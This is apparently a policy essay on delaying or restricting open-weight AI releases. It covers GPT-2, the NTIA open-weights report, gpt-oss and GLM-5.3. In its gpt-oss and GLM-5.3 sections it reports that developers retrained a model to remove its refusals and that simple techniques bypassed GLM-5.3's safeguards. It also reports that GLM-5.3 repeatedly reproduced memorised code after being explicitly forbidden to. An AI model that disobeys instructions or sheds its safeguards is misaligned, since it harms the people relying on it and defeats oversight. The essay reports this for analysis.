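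Researchers outside the four partner institutions lost the most. The Brown team tried several times to get details of the model and its evaluation from OpenAI, without success, and then had to spend $50,000 on computing power to reproduce a model that already existed. Partners had to accept a demanding contract that required them to report to OpenAI every four weeks, submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and accept unlimited liability while OpenAI's was strictly limited. Solaiman and colleagues admit that such agreements took extensive negotiation and could disadvantage researchers with little computing power, and that each added partner increased the risk of leaks.

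Chatham House sees a larger harm, because it places GPT-2 near the beginning of OpenAI's move away from openness. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service. If the GPT-2 episode made it respectable to keep models closed, the delay it caused was much longer than nine months. But OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to sell access to its models, and might have done so anyway.

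### What a harmless outcome can prove

GPT-2 did no serious harm that anyone has noticed. Clark wrote five years later that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems and less seriously than he had expected. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, published in April 2026, suggests that substitutes were probably part of the reason. It quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who said in 2019 that staging was not very useful for such an easily copied model but might set a precedent. For years few developers followed that precedent. Most tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, and the delays before open-weight releases in 2025 and 2026 were much shorter than GPT-2's.

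OpenAI later came to regard its caution over GPT-2 as excessive, and its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the model as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared lessons at each step, which is how it says it releases models now. He considers the caution necessary and responsible, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*.

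Other writers draw lessons for today's models. Marcus treats GPT-2 in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as an early case of a company using talk of danger for publicity, which he thinks Anthropic did again in 2026. The blogger thezvi warns in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* against concluding that OpenAI merely "looked silly" without working out exactly why its decision was a mistake.

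The delay didn't prevent a disaster, since the Brown copy was public from August, before the stronger detector existed, and no wave of abuse followed. GPT-2 was harmless because it was too weak and awkward to use, regardless of any preparations people made in those months. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in February, so the delay could still have been a sensible precaution.

In the earlier example, a developer who sees a 15 percent risk that a model is dangerous should wait, even though the model will prove safe 17 times in 20. Suppose an optimist had put the chance of serious harm from GPT-2 at 2 percent and a pessimist had put it at 20 percent. Both would have expected a harmless result, with probabilities of 98 and 80 percent. Someone who began by giving the two views equal weight should now be only about 55 percent confident that the optimist was right. Reaching 90 percent would take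 eleven harmless releases of comparable models.

Defenders of the delay have to show that the risk looked serious enough on the evidence of the time, and that waiting was likely to reveal something. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the delay, since it would excuse a delay of any length. On that test, a few months' delay in February 2019 seems defensible to me as a precaution that did little harm, but the case for holding back the largest model was very weak once the Brown copy was out. Anthropic had much better evidence of risk in April 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity defenders. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

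## Keeping the option to restrict: the US government's 2024 report on open weights

The asymmetry argument applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a single model. In October 2023 President Biden raised a similar question about all powerful models when he ordered the Commerce Department to report on those whose weights anyone can download. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. That July it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

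The order covered "dual-use" models, meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting their release nor ruled out doing so in future. It advised the government to let developers publish for now, watch for danger, and keep the option to restrict some models later. Under the asymmetry argument, by contrast, a developer who is in doubt should hold back.

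It had compared three approaches.

| Approach | What the government would do | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Ban or license some releases, control exports of weights, or require staged release | Fewer people could misuse the most dangerous models | Slower research; investment moves abroad; little effect if other countries publish |
| Monitor | Gather evidence and build the capacity to respond | Openness continues while the government learns | Costly for the government and small companies; the risks of open weights remain |
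| Accept or promote | Leave the matter to industry, or support open models with subsidies and purchasing rules | Lightest burden on developers | Government understands the risks less well and can do less about them |

Mandatory staged release counts as a restriction because the law, rather than the developer, would control the timing. In a comment included in NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Anthony Barrett proposed a version in which developers would start with hosted or otherwise secured access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient time.

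### NTIA's reasons

On competition, NTIA started from the fact that a leading model takes vast resources to train but few to copy. A successful company can spend its earnings on a better model and drive out its competitors, so the market may end up with a few entrenched firms. Open weights partly counter this, because a start-up can build on a published model without training its own, and no provider can cut off its access.

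NTIA was more confident about open models' effect on competition in its summary than in its analysis. The summary credits them with taking control of the market away from a few large developers. In the chapter on competition, NTIA says they are unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because so few companies can afford the computing power. It expects the gains to come among businesses that build applications, and warns that open weights could make the industry look more competitive than it is. The chapter has held up better than the summary, since open models' share of American business use fell in the year DeepSeek published R1.

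NTIA also accepted that developers "cannot rescind access" to published weights, and noted that Mistral had released one model as a torrent. It concluded that restrictions work best before an ability first appears in an open model, since nobody may be able to remove it completely afterwards.

NTIA still advised against restricting open weights, because nobody had shown that they added enough danger beyond what closed models and other tools already made possible. It also thought a ban would cut off much of the research that could show how much danger they add.

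### The consultation

In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) made the national security case for caution on behalf of CNAS. Withers called release "effectively irreversible" and warned that published models undermine American chip controls, since Chinese laboratories can download models that they lack the chips to train. The submission suggested encouraging the spread of American models about as good as China's, or slightly better, while discouraging the release of the strongest. That advice assumed that the best open models would be American, but Hedlin notes that by September 2026 most of the capable open models were Chinese.

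The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and drawn from a mix of sectors and disciplines, took a middle position in its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024). It asked for a strong bias towards openness together with "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests that match the risk of a release.

Databricks, a data company, opposed restriction, saying the biggest risks were those a prohibition would create for productivity, science and competition. EleutherAI, a research group, argued that open weights let many people outside the large laboratories work on making models safer. Other commenters thought the US Constitution might protect publishing weights as free speech. Courts have not settled that question, and Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends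 building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, defended the report's policy two months after publication in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024). He argued that it is more than "wait and see" because it asks the government to invest in the staff and systems needed to detect harms and respond to them. His defence holds only if the government makes that investment.

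### Reversible policy, irreversible releases

A government can reverse a policy of openness by forbidding publication later, but the new rule would apply only to models that developers had not yet published. Monitoring therefore keeps open the option to restrict future models, but not those already published.

That is a reasonable price if danger grows gradually. Suppose successive open models raise the expected yearly harm from misuse from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. The government becomes alarmed at 2 and needs one more release to pass a rule. Society has to live with the model that does 4 units of harm but avoids 8 and everything beyond it. Now suppose the harm stays at 1 for several releases and then jumps to 50. The government becomes alarmed only when the damaging model is already public, and its rule can prevent nothing except something worse. (The numbers are invented.)

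NTIA would guard against a sudden jump by watching closed models, which usually gain an ability first. It calls the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". Officials can test the best closed models to see what open models will probably be able to do some months later. The industry works like an unplanned staged release, with closed models as the early stage.

The runway helps only if it is longer than the time the government needs to act. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a runway of four to seven months for hacking. If officials take two months to confirm a danger and three to put a rule into force, seven months would leave two to spare, but four would be one too few. NTIA's study took nine months from the president's order to publication, and it recommended monitoring.

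Governments can move faster than that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. But the department was dealing with one American company whose model could be switched off, and lawyers dispute the extent of the power it used. To act that quickly on open weights, officials would have to decide in advance which test results would trigger which rules.

NTIA proposed a similar approach, in which the government would choose a warning sign, a threshold and a set of possible responses for each risk. Choosing the threshold is hard. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group warned against relying on the computing power used in training, because an image generator can do harm with comparatively little. NTIA found the same problem with model size. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights was too small to meet the order's definition, but on a number of tests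 it beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which did meet it.

The length of the runway is also hard to predict. Withers expected that rising costs, secrecy and a shortage of good training data might widen the gap between open and closed models, but the gap roughly halved within a year on the science test that Nagle and Yue used. There may be no runway if an open model gains a dangerous ability first, or if users unlock one in a model that passed its tests. A runway is also of limited use against foreign developers. NTIA conceded that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries with capable developers do not restrict weights.

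### How sure does a government need to be?

In AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks proposes a stricter standard than NTIA's. He argues that risk depends on how likely a harm is, how large it would be, and how confident we can be in both estimates. In his view, rules restricting open models should require a minimum level of confidence in the evidence, because nobody would accept limits on speech, groceries or electricity without specific proof of harm. The industry letter of July 2026 similarly calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

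Brooks concedes that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if people discover its dangers only after release. His evidence may therefore arrive too late to be useful. NTIA admits that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers have built or released a model with the relevant ability. A government that requires proof of harm from open weights before restricting them has to allow at least one harmful release.

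Low confidence can also be a reason to wait. Suppose one credible expert puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1 percent and another puts it at 30 percent. Someone who trusts them equally should put it at 15.5 percent. That is within the range of about 11 to 20 percent where waiting one period was the better choice in the earlier option-value example, provided the wait settled the question. If the wait would settle nothing, publishing was better, and Brooks's argument is strong in that case because the delay would have no natural end.

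The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on whether anyone can get it before release. Brooks's standard is workable for dangers that tests can detect, such as skill at breaking into networks, and he accepts outside testing before publication. But when nobody knows how to test for a danger, his standard always favours release, however bad the possible outcome.

### What became of the option

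In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On his first day in office, Donald Trump repealed the 2023 order that had commissioned the NTIA report, and in May the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the export rule.

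In July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan moved from NTIA's second approach towards its third. The plan promotes open models, leaves the decision to publish to developers, and assigns NTIA to encourage small businesses to adopt them. It keeps part of the monitoring, as it calls for CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

Officials were also discussing restrictions on Chinese models in private that year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four proposals:

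- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a licence,
- an official warning against using their models,
- an order making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches, and
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models.

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four proposals. The proposals came back after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. Silicon Valley protested, and the administration turned to making American open models more competitive.

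The option to restrict had become harder to use. In 2024 a ban would have upset mainly researchers and a few developers, but two years later many American companies relied on cheap Chinese models and had reason to oppose one. Jeremy Howard objected that licensing creates licence holders who will defend it, and openness likewise creates users who will defend it.

When the administration did threaten Moonshot, it was over alleged theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, and that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions for covert copying on an industrial scale would be "on the table". In the same week, British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other leading models, so the evidence for restricting it as a weapon was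 weak.

On 4 August the White House showed technology companies its framework for testing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the next morning that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. The framework is voluntary, and the White House does not plan to publish it. It does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities will be tested. China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models may face review later if their abilities improve sharply.

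American policy is now stricter towards releases that a company can reverse than towards those it can't. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The policy also makes some sense on NTIA's reasoning, because testing closed models gives early warning about open ones. But there is no public plan for acting on a bad result. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, the abilities that Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 would have reached open models between August and November.

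### Could the United States enforce a ban?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether the government could implement one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that a ban may be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. A writer in Tech Policy Press disagrees, because most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on computers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of these companies. The writer draws an analogy to gun bans, arguing that they improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns.

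Both can be right, because a ban would have the same limits as an attempt to withdraw GLM-5.2. It would stop most ordinary users, but not a government or criminal group with its own copy and computers. A government that waits until after publication to restrict a model therefore gives up much of the benefit of openness and removes only part of the danger. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Rules that apply before publication are more effective, but the United States can impose them only on developers within its reach, and the strongest open models come from China.

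Some proposals avoid an outright ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring every model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before its maker can sell or offer it in the American market. Another contributor to Just Security wants the government to build an evidence base on the risks of Chinese models, much as NTIA advised two years earlier. Brookings compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home, and recommends faster innovation instead.

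*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The government was limiting what public bodies may buy, while Anthropic and other companies strengthened their own defences against copying. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

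The US federal government still places no general restriction on publishing weights, and the Jamestown Foundation says the government has no legal tools to regulate weights that are already public. China is moving towards a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones within the country. If China adopts that system, its officials will have more say than US officials over which new open models Americans can download.

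## Testing and short delays before publication: gpt-oss and GLM-5.3

Developers can test a model before publishing its weights without a government requiring it. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2025 with gpt-oss, and the Chinese company Z.ai did so a year later with GLM-5.3. Each delayed publication by less than a month for safety reasons. OpenAI used the time to test how dangerous a skilled attacker could make its model. Z.ai had already measured strong hacking skills in its model and wanted selected security partners to work with it before publication.

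### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release indefinitely. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it could not pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published the two models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights, on 5 August.

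Developers commonly test an open model by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, with the same tools OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They assumed an attacker with expertise, suitable data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

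They compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" in both fields. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model rated High in biology gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In biology, they also compared the retrained model with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

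| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Worse on hacking exercises; both scored zero on simulated networks without hints |
| Compared with open models | Usually the best, mostly by small margins | Not compared |

Part of the gain in biology came from the model no longer refusing. It was good at answering written questions but still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above R1.

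The model's poor hacking results came mostly from general weaknesses. It wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that 264 practice challenges added little, because the model already had a lot of general training for working on its own.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish.

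This was a better test than the one OpenAI gave GPT-2 in 2019, because the company had written down beforehand what would count as a bad result. But OpenAI still set the threshold and judged the result itself.

Waiting also made the release look safer, though the model hadn't changed. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking both appeared in July, after SecureBio had finished its analysis. Each raised the level of capability already available to anyone, which lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss. Marginal risk comparisons have the same weakness as OpenAI's stage-by-stage comparisons of GPT-2, since many small steps can add up to a dangerous one. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

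The team also tested a protection that might have outlasted publication. Before building gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related training data. The team compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full data, and the two did about equally well in biology. This suggests that a developer would have to remove much more than half of the data, but it doesn't refute the idea of leaving dangerous knowledge out entirely.

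### What a worst-case test misses

Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was small and had gaps, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not try teaching it the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. However, they also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those and overstated the risk that releasing gpt-oss would add.

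A harder problem is that a test can include only the training methods its designers know. For example, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June, and all the improvement came from further training on longer and more varied tasks. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent in two months. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the hacking skills developed faster than the company had expected.

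So a tester who used OpenAI's method on GLM-5.2 in June would have had to guess Z.ai's next training recipe to find out how capable the model could become. In 2025, extra training on hacking had barely made gpt-oss better at it. That result applied to one fairly weak model and one year's methods, and it would have been a bad guide to what further training could do for a stronger model a year later.

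A test with such gaps can still be worth a short delay. In the earlier option-value example, a test had to catch about 74 percent of dangerous models to justify waiting, because the wait used up half of the model's benefit. A three-week delay loses much less. If it loses a twentieth of the benefit, waiting is better if the test catches at least about 8 percent of dangerous models. This assumes that a bad result would stop the release, since even an accurate test has no option value if it can't change the decision.

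### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release.

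The company published scores on three hacking tests at the outset. CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and confirm they are real. ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether it can build attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
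| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

On these figures, GLM-5.3 found flaws as well as the best closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was much worse than they were at turning flaws into attacks, and much better than earlier open models. (The model card lists Anthropic's model as Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.)

According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, Z.ai adjusted the six-hour limit for each model's speed, so it does not measure clock time. The company also notes that Z.ai's list of the models it ran on ExploitGym leaves out the American ones, so their scores come from elsewhere.

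During the delay, selected security partners were to evaluate the model in controlled settings. Z.ai said it would then widen access but limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It also started a programme to check open-source software for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that, by Z.ai's own count, its models had by then found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers.

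Z.ai's model card gives benchmark scores and the conditions of each test, but no results from the partners' security assessment, so readers can't tell whether the assessment changed anything. Z.ai had also announced the publication date before the assessment was complete. It could have cancelled, but it named no result that would make it do so. OpenAI, by contrast, had a threshold for cancelling and had not set a publication date.

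Much of what Z.ai strengthened would not protect the model once people could download it. The company had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these protect only the hosted version. It had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but people who download the weights can train the refusals away, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the published model, Axios reports. The rule that only verified users may have the sensitive functions therefore applied only to customers of Z.ai's own service.

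According to noze, the GLM-5.3 weights appeared on 25 August, three days early, which makes the delay eleven days. Moonshot had also taken eleven days to publish the weights of Kimi K3 after announcing the model in July, and if Wagner is right, it didn't present the wait as a safety measure. The first Chinese release delayed for safety thus took no longer than an ordinary one.

Z.ai's licence requires companies with more than 10 billion dollars in yearly revenue to pass a security review before they sell access to the model. Z.ai decides the scope of the review. This gives it some control over the largest cloud providers, but none over a criminal who has a copy. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model about 94,000 times and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version whose licence lacks this condition, about 441,000 times. By then, volunteers had also made compressed versions of the full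 model for cheaper machines.

### Anthropic's report and the replies

On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested the alarm might exceed the threat. British and American government testers had run Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. But these results were for K3, and GLM-5.3 had just scored far higher on the same benchmark.

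On 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It concludes that the model, like Claude Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks by itself. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

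The harsher findings in Anthropic's report concern GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues conclude that lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders benefit from the model too.

The contrast with Claude is real, but it is mostly between a published model and a hosted one. Even if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse far more firmly, a skilled downloader could still have removed the refusals. Better safeguards would have stopped people who don't know how to do that or who rely on a hosted version. That would have helped, since many criminals are not machine learning engineers, but somebody would soon have uploaded a version without refusals that they could use, as people have done with thousands of other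 models.

Anthropic also sells a competing closed model. The blogger jyn notes this financial motive in *a year to fix security* but believes the warning anyway. About three weeks earlier, jyn had written that the release of GLM-5.3-Flash would soon end the head start that defenders got from early access to closed models, because anyone could now get a cheap model capable of dangerous hacking.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. In Blanco's summary, Lambert argues that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against an immediate disaster, but only weak evidence about the danger in general, because someone who runs the model on their own machines leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators often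 can't tell which model an attacker used. Attackers do use open tools. According to Axios, researchers found in the week of Z.ai's announcement that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Lambert reopened the question at the end of the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He describes a wave of critical software flaws that became public in October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on the people who repair such flaws "seems like the system working". When defenders disclose a flaw, attackers learn of it too, but programmers can at least start on the repair. Neither the October flaws nor Lambert's view that the risks have begun to materialise establishes how much GLM-5.3 contributed.

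*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular then tested the published model. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source software. Code it remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined. When they explicitly forbade it to reproduce such code, it repeatedly did so anyway.

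High scores for finding flaws in well-known software may therefore partly reflect memory. Irregular saw the same habit in closed models, so the comparison with open models is probably less distorted than the scores. The disobedience also matters to defenders who want to let the model act freely on their own systems.

The political argument changed little, and Huang and Amodei were still on opposite sides in October. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) also cites Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper argued against publishing some highly capable models. She considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

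### How far open models trail

Defenders got most of their preparation time from the usual lag of open models behind closed ones. To measure this lag, AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that had about the same scores, and counted the months between their releases. For hacking, it measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, and in July 2026 it estimated that the lag had narrowed to four to seven months.

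GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI also found a four-month gap when it compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

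AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If Anthropic's comparison is right, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in four to five months. Irregular's results suggest a longer gap for multi-stage attacks, because it first saw similar progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks.

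Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this kind of gap an adaptation buffer. It begins when the first developer reaches a new ability, usually at great expense, and ends when the ability is cheap and widely available. Toner argues that trying to keep AI abilities out of the wrong hands permanently will fail because the cost of reproducing them keeps falling, so governments and companies should use the buffer to prepare.

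Under the asymmetry argument, a developer waits in order to decide whether to publish. An adaptation buffer gives it a reason to wait even if it assumes that someone will eventually publish an equivalent model, because people can repair things in the meantime. The delay is then justified even without uncertainty, provided that defences improve during it.

The buffer between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave defenders time to find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 in critical software. jyn thinks models can find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that the hard remaining task is to deploy the fixes.

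Others think defenders have little time left. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a joint warning in June from the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a sign that they no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be limited to well-meaning users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants the debate to move on from denying attackers the best models. Both wrote about GLM-5.2, before any open model was close to Mythos Preview. Their view has held up, but that doesn't mean a few more months would have been worthless.

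### What a hold of days can buy

If AISI's estimate is right, a two-week delay lengthens the buffer by 7 to 11 percent. The buffer shrank by two to three months between 2025 and mid-2026, so the delay would recover between a sixth and a quarter of that loss. For dangers like engineered viruses, where defences may take years to build, two weeks provides almost nothing except time for a test.

The common objection that one developer's delay achieves little if rivals publish applies much more strongly to long delays than to short ones. Suppose a rival will publish an equivalent model at some point in the next 100 days, with every day equally likely. A developer that holds its model for 14 days then delays the ability's spread by 13 days on average, because the rival will probably not publish within that time. Holding the model for 100 days delays the spread by only 50 days on average, and holding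 it for a year gains nothing more, because the rival's model is out by then. These figures are invented, but in general a hold much shorter than the likely gap between rival releases delays the spread by nearly the full length of the hold.

The effect of a delay depends more on whether an equivalent model is already available. In August 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3, which scored 80.0 percent on CyberGym, compared with 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3, so the hold withheld little capability from people who wanted to find flaws. It withheld more from people who wanted to build attacks, since K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent. GLM-5.2 was also public, and a laboratory with skills like Z.ai's could have trained it further, though that would probably have taken longer than two weeks.

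Eleven days were too short for outsiders to publish their findings before the weights were released. CAISI's assessment came 23 days after the weights, Anthropic's came 35 days after, and Irregular's took about two months to appear in the press. In July, AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 only once its weights were public. Testers spent some of the time before publication on writing and review, and they could have finished sooner with earlier access. But a developer that wants independent results before irreversibly releasing its weights should probably expect to wait a month or more, and give testers the model on the first day.

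A month's delay of that kind would do little harm by the measure used for gpt-oss, and it would let someone other than the developer judge whether the model had crossed a threshold. If Z.ai had published on 25 September instead of 25 August, it would have had CAISI's findings first, though it would still have needed to decide beforehand which findings would make it withhold the weights.

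## A 2026 model that weighs permanent release against central control

A delay before publication gives defenders a head start only if they start using the model before attackers get an equivalent one. In July 2026, Commey built a welfare model around that race. Unlike the economic models of AI adoption, it includes terms for substitutes and for the lasting harm of central control, so it is a more direct test of the asymmetry argument.

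### Four policies and three kinds of actor

A laboratory has finished a model that is useful for both attack and defence. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses one of four policies:

- controlled access, in which the laboratory hosts the model or admits only approved users, for good;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model now and the laboratory publishes the weights, with safeguards, after a set period of up to two years;
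- open weights with safeguards, published at once;
- open weights with few restrictions, published at once.

Three groups respond. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. They can also strip the safeguards from a published model. Opportunistic attackers seldom look for substitutes, but more of them appear when a capable model is easy to get. Defenders are the many companies, public bodies and volunteer programmers who protect systems.

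Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long it has been looking. In the baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose all the model's values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

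The yearly harm depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and it grows faster as the gap widens. Opportunistic misuse adds to it. The welfare from a policy is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

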